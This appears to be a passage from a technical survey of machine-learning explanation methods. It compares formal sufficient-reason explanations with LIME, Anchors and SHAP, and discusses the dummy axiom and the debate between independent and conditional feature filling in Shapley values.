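This procedure also avoids selecting ignored features, which greedy search can do even with exact precisions. In the "not bad" example, a search that adds words one at a time may begin with the ignored word "film". A search that removes words drops "film", since "not" and "bad" together guarantee the answer, and then can drop neither of the others. One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so a feature that can't be dropped from a larger set can't be dropped from a smaller one either. Precision lacks this property, since protecting one more word can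 lower it.

### Three kinds of error

The same solver can check an explanation from another source. It fixes the listed features and searches for an input that the model labels differently. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that anchors should pass this check, since Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features don't matter.

Audits of this kind can uncover three different errors, and only one of them breaks the dummy axiom:

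| Error | Example | Breaks the dummy axiom? |
|---|---|---|
| The list is insufficient | "good", for a model that requires both "very" and "good" | No |
| The list contains a redundant feature | "great, superb", when "great" is enough | No |
| The list contains an ignored feature | "great, indie" | Yes |

In a sufficient list, an ignored feature is always redundant, but a redundant feature is often one that the model uses.

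Ignatiev and colleagues used Anchors to explain the model's prediction for the pit viper and got the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins, therefore reptile". These four conditions are not sufficient for that prediction. A toad in the same data also meets them, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail and is not venomous.

The rule has a second fault, which they do not mention. None of the seven trees uses hair or teeth, so half of the anchor's features are dummies. This is another instance of the "indie" problem, but with a table of animals instead of a text and a model whose weights came from training. The example does not show whether the search or sampling error added the two features.

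They also have a procedure that repairs insufficient rules. It tests the features outside the rule first, to keep as many of the original ones as possible. For the pit viper, it kept "no milk" and "no fins" and dropped hair and teeth, as the proof guarantees. A much simpler check, reading off which features the tree uses, would also have caught hair and teeth.

### The audit of LIME and Anchors

For the main audit, Ignatiev and colleagues trained larger boosted tree models, with 50 trees per class, each up to three questions deep, on five public datasets covering income (adult), loans (lending), reoffending (recidivism and compas) and credit risk (german). They explained the model's prediction for every distinct row and gave each explanation to the solver. LIME requires the user to set how many features it lists, so they used the size of a minimal sufficient reason for the same row.

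| Dataset | Rows | LIME: insufficient | LIME: redundant | LIME: minimal | Anchors: insufficient | Anchors: redundant | Anchors: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
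| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The high rates of insufficiency are less serious than they look. A single counterexample among all possible rows is enough to fail an explanation, but Anchors requires only that the label stay the same in 95% of the altered copies it generates, so an anchor can meet that standard and still fail. The audit does show that readers should not take an anchor as a guarantee.

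The columns for redundant features cover only sufficient explanations, so the low figures for Anchors are weak evidence of how many unnecessary features it reports overall. On the german dataset, only 14.7% of LIME's lists were sufficient, and nearly all of those contained a redundant feature.

Ignatiev and colleagues did not count features that the model ignores, but their results for one dataset show that few anchors could have listed one. An explanation in the "minimal" column cannot contain an ignored feature. On lending, 97% of anchors were minimal, so at most 3% listed an ignored feature. On german, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 99.9%, which is too high to be informative.

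Guarantees make explanations longer. On the german dataset, anchors averaged 2.2 of the 21 features, while minimal sufficient reasons averaged 9.0. On the recidivism dataset, the averages were 3.3 and 6.0 of the 15 features.

This audit did not include SHAP. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) later tested LIME, SHAP and Anchors on decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or 1. In tests that allowed every combination of feature values, it reports consistently low rates of sufficiency for all three explainers, and most of the sufficient explanations contained redundant features. The paper also includes tests that use background knowledge about how features are related. Without this knowledge, a counterexample might be a person who cannot exist, such as an unmarried husband.

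For decision trees, one can compare an explanation with the path that an input follows from the root to a leaf. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) found that anchors often include features that are not tested on this path. Including such features is closer to the "indie" error than insufficiency is, but it is a different error because the tree may test the feature on another branch, in which case the feature is not a dummy.

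### Claimed and true precision

A fairer test of Anchors is to check the precision it reports. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019) for binarized neural networks with three internal blocks and about 25 neurons per layer. Such a network can be written as a logical formula. An anchor's precision is then the number of inputs that fit the anchor and get the original label, divided by the number of all inputs that fit the anchor.

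Exact counting was too slow even for these small networks, so the researchers used an approximate counter, ApproxMC3. Its default settings guarantee only a loose bound on the error, but earlier studies had found typical errors of about 4%.

They computed anchors for 300 random inputs from each of three datasets. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three. The counted precision was lower:

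| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, similar inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

An input is "similar" here if it differs from the original in at most half of the features outside the anchor. So on the Adult dataset, a reported precision of 0.99 corresponded on average to a counted precision of about 0.65.

Part of this gap may arise because the two numbers measure different things. The counter weights every combination of feature values equally, including combinations that rarely occur in real data. An explainer that samples from real data will draw few of them. To allow for this, the researchers who studied decision trees also ran Anchors on uniformly sampled data, and its explanations were still neither short nor precise.

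Accurate precisions would not keep ignored features out of anchors, since adding "indie" to an anchor does not lower its precision.

### Explainers that see only samples

The solver needs the whole model. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, examine what an explainer can guarantee when it has the model's outputs for only a sample of inputs. They treat a set of features as sufficient if every input in the sample that matches the explained input on those features also has the same label. This makes the problem easy, since with $m$ inputs and $n$ features, checking a set takes on the order of $mn$ steps and finding a minimal one takes about $mn^2$.

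They propose ten axioms for such explainers and prove that some of them conflict. The most important conflict involves four requirements. An explanation must consist of feature values of the input itself, every input must get at least one explanation, no explanation may contain a feature that the sample shows to be unnecessary, and explanations of different labels must never fit the same input. The proof uses a sample of three inputs:

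| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Label | Minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A | feature 2 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | B | feature 1 = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | C | feature 1 = 0, feature 2 = 0 |

An input with the value 1 for both features fits the explanations for A and for B. The explainer could not have detected this contradiction because the input is not in the sample.

Amgoud and colleagues would give up the ban on unnecessary features. They argue that people affected by a decision have a legal right to an explanation in some places, and that contradictory explanations are errors. Their own example shows how long the resulting explanations can be. In a zoo dataset of 101 animals with 16 features, "gives milk" is a minimal explanation for why the antelope is a mammal, and "has feathers" for why the crow is a bird. These explanations would contradict each other for a feathered animal that gives milk.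 An explanation of the antelope that avoids every possible contradiction lists 14 of the 16 features, and removing any of the 14 would allow a contradiction.

They also describe how to get short explanations without contradictions: the explainer builds a decision tree that matches the model on the sample, then explains the tree instead. The explanation for the antelope is again "gives milk", and the one for the crow is "no milk, has feathers". But the tree may disagree with the model on any input outside the sample.

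Some researchers in this school would therefore also accept explanations that include unnecessary features. Banning those features would still not be enough to satisfy the dummy axiom. For example, a model might output the value of feature 1 and ignore feature 2, and the sample might contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1). In this sample, "feature 2 = 0" is sufficient for the output 0, and nothing can be removed from it. The explanation consists entirely of an ignored feature, although there is no random noise and the explainer has made no mistake. Only an input in which the two features differ would reveal the problem. An explainer that alters features independently will soon produce such an input, but a dataset with strongly correlated features may never contain one.

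### Irrelevant features and dummy features

The school also criticises Shapley values, even exact ones. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) set out to compare the SHAP software with exact values for small yes-or-no models. They found that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. They then noticed what they considered a deeper problem in the exact values.

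On this view, a feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason for that prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. Exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score and a relevant feature a score of zero.

The loan model from the discussion of the dummy axiom shows the first of these. It approves an application if the applicant has a high income ($x_1 = 1$) or owns a house ($x_2 = 1$). For an applicant with a high income and no house, the input is (1, 0) and the output is 1. High income alone guarantees approval and is the only minimal sufficient reason, so $x_2$ is irrelevant to this prediction.

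Huang and Marques-Silva define the value $v(S)$ of a set of features as the model's average output when those features keep their values and the others vary uniformly. Three of the four possible applicants get a loan, so $v(\varnothing) = 3/4$. Among applicants without a house the share is $v(\{2\}) = 1/2$. Among those with a high income it is 1, whether or not we also know about the house. The Shapley values are

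$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac38, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-1\right)=-\tfrac18.$$

An irrelevant feature has received a score of −1/8. This does not violate the dummy axiom, because home ownership decides the outcome for applicants with a low income, so $x_2$ is not a dummy. Relevance changes from one prediction to the next, as the four possible applicants show:

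| Input | Output | Minimal sufficient reasons | Is $x_2$ relevant? | Shapley value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | {1, 2} | Yes | −3/8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | {2} | Yes | 3/8 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | {1} | No | −1/8 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | {1} and {2} | Yes | 1/8 |

A feature is a dummy exactly when it is irrelevant to every prediction. We have already seen that a dummy never appears in a minimal sufficient reason. Conversely, if $j$ is not a dummy, some input changes its label when only $j$ changes. For that input, the other features together are not sufficient, so every minimal sufficient reason must contain $j$. Requiring a score of zero for every feature irrelevant to a given prediction is therefore much stronger than the dummy axiom.

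### Does the score answer a different question?

The natural defence of Shapley values is that −1/8 correctly answers a different question. A minimal sufficient reason identifies the facts that guaranteed the loan, while a Shapley value measures how much each fact changes the average outcome. Not owning a house lowers an applicant's chances from 3/4 to 1/2 if nothing else is known, and this applicant got the loan despite it. A bank employee might well want to know that. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading if it doesn't match relevance, so their conclusion that Shapley values mislead depends on accepting relevance as the standard.

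Shapley values are harder to defend in some of their examples. One model has two yes-or-no features and returns 1 whenever feature 1 is present. If feature 1 is absent, it returns 3/2 when feature 2 is present and −1/2 when it is not. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2.

The zero is the average of two effects that cancel. If feature 1 comes first, it raises the average output from 3/4 to 1. If feature 2 comes first, the average output is 5/4, and feature 1 then lowers it to 1. A defender can explain the zero, but someone who sees only the scores would conclude that feature 1 did not matter.

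Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model, one without sudden jumps, in which feature 1 again guarantees the output but scores 0, while the irrelevant feature 2 scores 1/2. According to *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), for any number of features from four up, there are yes-or-no models in which no feature has a larger score in absolute value than an irrelevant one. These constructed examples prove that Shapley values can be a poor guide to what guarantees a prediction, but they don't show how often this happens in models people use.

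### Corrected scores

The school's remedy is to keep Shapley's formula but change the game it is applied to. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) gives a set of features the value 1 if the set is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant to the prediction. Dummy features are irrelevant to every prediction, so the corrected scores also satisfy the dummy axiom.

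The idea resembles an application of Shapley values that *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces to 1954 work by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, in which a coalition of voters either has enough votes to pass a bill or does not. A sufficient set of features corresponds to a winning coalition. The applicant with a high income and no house gets corrected scores of 1 for income and 0 for the house. An applicant with both gets 1/2 for each.

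The corrected scores discard some information. They are never negative, so they cannot show that a fact counted against the applicant. They also treat a set that preserves the label for all but one of a million inputs the same as a useless set.

Létoffé and colleagues describe a program called nuSHAP that estimates these scores by permutation sampling, which gives irrelevant features exactly zero.

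nuSHAP satisfies the dummy axiom only if it can decide exactly whether a set of features is sufficient. For complex models, it checks sufficiency on a sample of inputs instead, and the axiom no longer holds. For example, suppose a model ignores feature 2 and the sample is (0, 0) and (1, 1). Either feature alone looks sufficient, so each gets a corrected score of 1/2.

They compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven datasets, with models from logistic regression to an image classifier, and gave both programs the same samples. They then scored how well the two rankings of the top five features agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0 for handwritten digits and at most 0.21 on several tables, but 0.84 on the iris flower data and about 0.7 on another small dataset. Their conclusion that the two have "essentially no correlation" is too strong for iris and the other small dataset. Disagreement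 between the rankings shows only that the scores measure different things.

### What a guarantee costs

To prove that a set of features is sufficient, a solver must in effect rule out every counterexample. For neural networks this problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Finding a minimal sufficient reason takes one such proof per feature. Finding the smallest one is harder because the solver has to compare many candidate sets and consider all inputs for each. On the german dataset, Ignatiev and colleagues needed 8 seconds on average to repair an anchor but 63 seconds to find a smallest explanation.

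Attribution scores do not avoid this problem. Huang and Marques-Silva point to a class of logical circuits for which exact Shapley values can be computed quickly. They argue that scores that respect relevance cannot be computed quickly for the same circuits unless P = NP.

Researchers have tried to reduce the computation or shorten the explanations by requiring slightly less than certainty. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) accepts a set of features if it preserves the label with a precision of at least 0.99. For binarized networks that tell handwritten zeros from eights, this cut the average explanation from 28.8 pixels to 10.1. But the average time rose from half a second to almost six minutes, and 11 runs hit the time limit. The method is slower because measuring precision is harder than finding a counterexample.

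Explanations that meet this looser standard also leave out features the model ignores, by the same argument as for exhaustive Anchors, provided the precisions are exact and every combination of feature values is weighted equally. Certainty about the prediction is a separate benefit that the dummy axiom does not require.

Formal methods also need a complete description of the model, so a solver cannot be used by someone who can reach the model only through a company's website or programming interface. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) presents an algorithm with guarantees for this situation. It needs only the model's outputs on chosen inputs. In effect, the algorithm learns a decision tree that imitates the model, but it builds only the branch followed by the input being explained, because the full tree could be far too large to build. The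 features on that branch form the explanation.

They prove that the algorithm is efficient and that its explanations are both small and precise. These guarantees address the main complaints in the audits, but they don't imply the dummy axiom, because a list can meet both the size and precision requirements and still include a feature the model ignores.

### How far formal methods have come

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, computed minimal sufficient reasons for neural networks that classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). To make the task manageable, however, they required only that the label stay the same when the pixels outside the reason change by up to a fixed amount.

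The method first replaces the network with a much smaller one by merging neurons that behave alike. The small network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so any set of pixels that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If a set is not sufficient for the small network, the program tests the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample does not work there, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This reduced computing time by between 36% and 56%.

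They also checked how often the explanations that Anchors gave for 100 images were sufficient in the same restricted sense:

| Images | Anchors: sufficient | Anchors: time | Formal method: sufficient | Formal method: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 0.56 s | 100% | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 1.17 s | 100% | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB | 17% | 0.14 s | 100% | 10,235 s |

The last figure is almost three hours for one traffic sign. Users who cannot wait that long may stop the program early. The explanation they get is still sufficient, because every set that the program holds along the way is sufficient. But they lose the guarantee of minimality, which keeps ignored features out, because pixels that the program has not yet tested remain in the set whether or not the network uses them. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the average explanation still contained 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409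 for the older method.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* reported in November 2026 that the programs that verify neural networks still do not scale to the most advanced ones. These include current language models, for which sampling-based explainers such as Anchors are slow but usable.

Some researchers instead build models that are easier to explain. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. One can then compute each feature's possible loss, which is the most that changing the feature could lower the total. A set of features is sufficient if the possible losses from all the other features add up to too little to change the label. A dummy feature has a possible loss of zero, so it can always be left out. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this structure to reduce the number of solver calls, which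 then grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

Such models cannot represent "not bad", because the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is present. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* therefore allows small groups of features to share a network, which makes the models considerably more accurate. It also proves that this makes finding a smallest sufficient explanation hard again, even if the groups never exceed a fixed size. When each feature has only a few possible values, such as a word being present or absent, a program can check the possible losses by trying all the values, without a verifier.

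## The view that an unused feature can deserve credit

Some researchers argue that an explanation can correctly give credit to a feature the model ignores. When features are correlated, an ignored feature can carry information about the features the model does read, and an explanation may reasonably reflect that. Most researchers who find an ignored feature in an explanation, however, regard it as an error and look for the cause.

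The disagreement is about how explainers based on Shapley values should treat missing features. Many of them replace these features with values from the data rather than fixed baseline values, then run the model many times and average the outputs.

### Two ways to fill the gaps

Suppose a model predicts income from age and years of work experience. To find the model's output for a 20-year-old whose experience is missing, the explainer has to fill in a value. Independent filling draws that value from everyone in the data, including people who have worked for 40 years. Conditional filling draws it only from other 20-year-olds.

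Write $x$ for the input being explained, $X$ for a random row of the data, $S$ for the features that are kept and $\bar S$ for the missing ones. The two methods give $S$ the values

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Independent filling takes all the missing values from the same row, so it preserves correlations among the missing features and breaks only their link to the kept ones. Researchers also call it interventional, marginal or off-manifold, and they call conditional filling observational or on-manifold. If all features are independent, both methods give the same scores. Otherwise the scores can differ greatly. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the definition of $v$ is often "the most consequential modelling choice" in this kind of explanation.

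The simplest example comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model has two yes-or-no features and returns $x_1$. It ignores $x_2$, but in the data $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$, and both are 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the values are:

| Features kept | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
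| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when the explainer keeps only $x_2$. Independent filling then draws $x_1$ at random, so the average output is 1/2. Conditional filling uses only rows where $x_2$ is 1, and $x_1$ is 1 in all of them.

With independent filling, $x_1$ raises the value from 1/2 to 1 in either order, so its Shapley value is 1/2 and that of $x_2$ is 0. With conditional filling, whichever feature comes first raises the value to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4. These scores are exact, so the ignored feature, $x_2$, gets half the credit even without sampling error or search.

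Janzing and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the Shapley formula's guarantee, which covers only players that add nothing to $v$. With conditional filling, $x_2$ adds 1/2 to the value of the empty set, so the guarantee does not cover it.

More copies make the effect larger. If the data contain nine unused copies of $x_1$ instead of one, conditional filling gives each of the ten features 0.05, so the unused copies together get 90% of the credit.

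### The case for conditional filling

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling, which is hard to compute, so they approximated it with independent filling. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, accepted the definition and tried to compute the values more accurately. They warn that assuming independence can give "very wrong" explanations, even for a linear model.

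Aas and colleagues tested both methods on a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. The scores were similar for features that were almost independent of the others, but very different for the highest balance on the checking account, which is correlated with many other features. They then sorted the features into twelve groups of correlated features and added up the scores in each. For one customer, the group credited with the largest increase in the risk of default under conditional filling was credited with the largest decrease under independent filling.

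The example shows that the choice matters, but not which answer is right. Aas and colleagues trust conditional filling more because it did better in their simulations, but they measured error as the distance from the exact conditional values, which assumes that those values are the right ones. They also write that it would be "very odd" to give a nonzero score to a feature that has no influence on the prediction, yet their preferred definition gives $x_2$ such a score.

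Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make a stronger argument, using an example with a known answer. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features each. In normal rows, all 20 features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the 1% of rows that are outliers, the first five features have the opposite value from the rest. A standard outlier detector classified every row correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five largest scores to the first five features.

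Independent filling failed this test for about a quarter of outliers when the data contained very little noise and for two-thirds when they contained the most. Conditional filling failed far less often. Independent filling fails because it combines parts of different rows. If it fills gaps in a row of ones with values from a row of zeros, it produces a mixture that never occurs in normal data, and the detector correctly flags it as an outlier. The explanation then depends on outliers that the explainer created.

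This failure involves only features that the model uses, so an explainer can satisfy the dummy axiom and still rank those features in the wrong order.

Frye and colleagues' other main argument does concern the axiom. The model that returns $x_1$ and a second model that returns $x_2$ give the same output for every row that can occur, because $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$. Independent filling still gives them opposite explanations, (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), while conditional filling gives (1/4, 1/4) for both.

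Now suppose that $x_1$ is a person's sex and $x_2$ is a perfect proxy for it. A company could replace the first model with the second, and independent filling would show no effect of sex, although nobody's prediction has changed. Frye and colleagues did something similar with census data, training a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then training it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The overall score for sex fell to zero with independent filling, but the explanations of the two networks were similar with conditional filling.

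They say conditional scores measure how much a model depends on the information in a feature, rather than on the feature itself. For a perfect model, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the probability of the correct label given the features in $S$, so the scores show how well each feature predicts the label. To check this, they trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much each feature improved accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest.

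This is useful to someone who wants to learn about drug use. It is also the main reason to doubt that conditional scores explain a model, since accurate models can have similar scores even when they use different features.

### The case against it

Sundararajan and Najmi have a similar worry about fairness but reach the opposite conclusion. A company may remove a feature from its model so that the feature plays no part in decisions. If conditional filling still gives the feature credit, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model uses it. In their diabetes model, conditional filling gave all seven unused features nonzero scores.

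The credit can be large. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model returns $y^2$ and ignores $x$. In almost all rows, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, but in one very rare row both are 5. The model returns 25 for that row, compared with an average of about 2.5. Conditional filling splits the difference equally, so $x$ and $y$ each get about 11.25.

The same thing happens to any row whose feature values all occur nowhere else in the data, which is common with precise measurements. Any single value then identifies the row, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and every feature ends up with the same score, whatever the model computes. This equal split results only from a shortage of data, unlike the one in the copied-feature example, which reflects a real relationship.

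An explainer can avoid this by treating similar values as equal. Sundararajan and Najmi tried two cutoffs for similarity, 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and found that the scores depended on the cutoff. Aas and colleagues instead estimate the conditional distribution with statistical models, and Frye and colleagues use neural networks. All these methods make the scores depend on assumptions about the data, though users may take the scores as an explanation of the model.

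Janzing and colleagues would object even if the conditional distribution were known exactly. They distinguish between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that $x_2$ is 1, we learn that $x_1$ is also 1 and can predict the output. If we set $x_2$ to 1 in the model's input and leave $x_1$ unchanged, the output doesn't change. In their view, an explanation of the model should describe the effect of setting values, which independent filling measures.

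The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world. Sex may influence occupation, or a third factor may influence two features, but the program receives only a row of numbers, and those numbers cause its output. Janzing and colleagues therefore held that SHAP's approximation was right and its definition was wrong. They wanted to stop others from "improving" the software by making it more faithful to the definition, and cite Aas and colleagues' work as an example.

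This only partly answers the objection that independent filling uses impossible inputs. Someone who wants to know what a program does when one input changes must be willing to try combinations that do not occur naturally. But a model's behaviour on such combinations may have little to do with its behaviour on real data, as the outlier detector shows. Independent filling guarantees that a feature the model ignores gets no credit, but the credit it gives to other features may explain little about the predictions people actually receive.

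### Explaining the model or the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose choosing the method according to the purpose. They consider independent filling better for explaining a particular model, and conditional filling better for using a model to study the world. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP, co-wrote the paper.

To illustrate the first purpose, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling.

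That result was almost guaranteed. The model was a logistic regression, which is linear before it converts its score into a probability. For a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and average feature values $\mu_i$, independent filling gives feature $i$ the score

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

which is exactly how much the output changes when $x_i$ is replaced by its average. The experiment also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others. In reality, someone who pays off a loan may change several correlated features at once.

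For the second purpose, they used the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then trained a Lasso model to predict it. Lasso tends to give a weight of zero to all but a few genes in a correlated group, so a gene that affects the response can be a dummy in the model. Conditional filling gives such genes some credit, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 than the ranking from independent filling.

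Chen and colleagues conclude that the dummy axiom is "not necessarily a useful axiom in general". For example, a biologist choosing genes for further tests does not care which of several correlated genes Lasso happened to select.

Their own follow-up weakens this conclusion. They replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a form of regression that spreads weight across correlated features. With independent filling, Elastic Net recovered more of the true genes than Lasso, and about as many as Lasso with conditional filling. Training Elastic Net took seconds, while computing the conditional filling took six hours. So the biologist can share credit among correlated genes by training a model that uses them all, and the explainer can still satisfy the dummy axiom.

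Conditional scores also depend on which unused columns the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index received credit when they added it to the explanation but not to the model, and the scores of the other features fell. They suggest this could help detect hidden bias, since an explainer can give credit to a sensitive feature that the developers removed, but they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

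Bias is the hardest case for their proposal. An auditor is asking about a particular model, which is a reason to use independent filling. But whether the model treats men and women differently also depends on how its inputs are related to sex in the population, so the auditor needs to know about both the model and the data.

### Attempts to reconcile the two

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third way to fill in the missing features, based on how features affect each other in the world. It treats each kept feature as if someone had set it to its value, then works out the effects on the missing features. In the copied-feature example, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_2$ has no effect on $x_1$, and the ignored feature gets 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 also makes $x_1$ equal to 1, and each feature gets 1/4. If a third factor causes both, the scores are the same as with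 independent filling. An unused feature thus gets credit only if it influences a feature the model uses. This is an attractive compromise, but it requires users to know the causal structure of their data.

The debate remains unresolved. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls it "ongoing" and notes that conditional filling requires difficult estimates. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), independent filling is the most common choice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents the choice as one between the model and the data, and compares both methods in a fairness audit on US census data. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the assumptions behind their scores and propose a ten-item checklist for this.

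The most ambitious synthesis is by Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*. They argue that "irrelevant" has several meanings and that none of them is correct for every purpose. Three of these meanings give different answers in the copied-feature example, if we take the outcome to be the model's output:

| Question | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing only this feature change the output? | Yes | No |
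| Is this feature statistically related to the output? | Yes | Yes |
| Does this feature add information about the output if we know the other feature? | No | No |

The dummy axiom is based on the first question. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the first and third questions have the same answer if the outcome is an exact function of the features, no feature can be worked out from the others, and some technical conditions hold. The copied feature violates the second condition, so even $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, adds no information once we know $x_2$.

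Both features get a conditional score of 1/4, which matches the second question in the table but neither of the others. A nonzero conditional score is therefore not evidence that the model reads a feature, or even that the feature adds information beyond the other features.

Raskutti and colleagues apply the same distinctions to fairness. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex. If $x_2$ is sex and $x_1$ is a perfect proxy for it, a model that returns $x_1$ fails this requirement completely, even though it never uses $x_2$. An auditor who relied on the score of 0 from independent filling would miss the problem, but the score of 1/4 would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the company had removed sex from the model.

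On this view, the dummy axiom is still a reasonable requirement for explanations of which features a model uses. Crediting an unused feature can be correct only if the explanation answers a different question, and users have to be told which question it answers. This is easier to do with a table of scores than with a short list of words.

### Anchors with a language model

The same choice arises when Anchors alters a text. Replacing each word with "UNK" independently of the others is a form of independent filling. It produces sentences that nobody would write, and Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences can fool a classifier. The released software also offers a form of conditional filling, in which BERT fills the gaps with words that suit the surrounding text.

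The proof that exhaustive Anchors leaves out ignored words doesn't cover BERT, because keeping an ignored word can change the words BERT puts in the other gaps. The ignored word can then even look more important than the words the model uses.

Take the text "not half bad" and a classifier that answers "positive" if both "not" and "bad" are present and "negative" otherwise. It ignores "half". Each word outside the anchor has a 1/2 chance of being removed, after which a language model fills the gaps. "Half" is a strong clue to the whole phrase, so suppose that the chances of ending up with both "not" and "bad" are as follows:

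| Text before the gaps are filled | Chance that the final text has both words |
|---|---|
| not half bad | 1 |
| not (gap) bad | 1 |
| not half (gap) | 0.96 |
| (gap) half bad | 0.96 |
| (gap) half (gap) | 0.92 |
| not (gap) (gap) | 0.44 |
| (gap) (gap) bad | 0.44 |

These invented numbers are enough to calculate the precision of every anchor that matters. If the anchor is "half", the four texts that contain it are equally likely, and both words are present in $(1+0.96+0.96+0.92)/4$, or 96%, of the final texts. If the anchor is "not", the average is $(1+1+0.96+0.44)/4$, or 85%, and "bad" gives the same result.

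| Anchor | Precision with "UNK" | Precision with the language model |
|---|---|---|
| half | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| not | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| bad | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| not, bad | 1 | 1 |

With "UNK", exhaustive Anchors returns "not, bad", the only pair that reaches the threshold of 0.95. With the language model, "half" is the only single word that reaches the threshold, so exhaustive Anchors always selects it over the longer "not, bad". Allowing an empty anchor would not change this, because its precision here is at most 0.84.

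The search is exhaustive and the precisions are exact, so neither a better search nor more samples would remove "half" from the explanation. The rule is true of the texts that the language model produces around "half", 96% of which are positive. But it misrepresents the classifier, which would still predict "positive" if "half" were deleted.

Realistic replacements do not always cause this problem. Suppose the software swaps each word for a similar one, as Ribeiro and colleagues originally proposed, and chooses each replacement based only on the word being replaced. Then keeping "half" has no effect on what happens to "not" and "bad", and the proof still works. The altered texts would be more natural than a string of placeholders, though the new words might not fit together.

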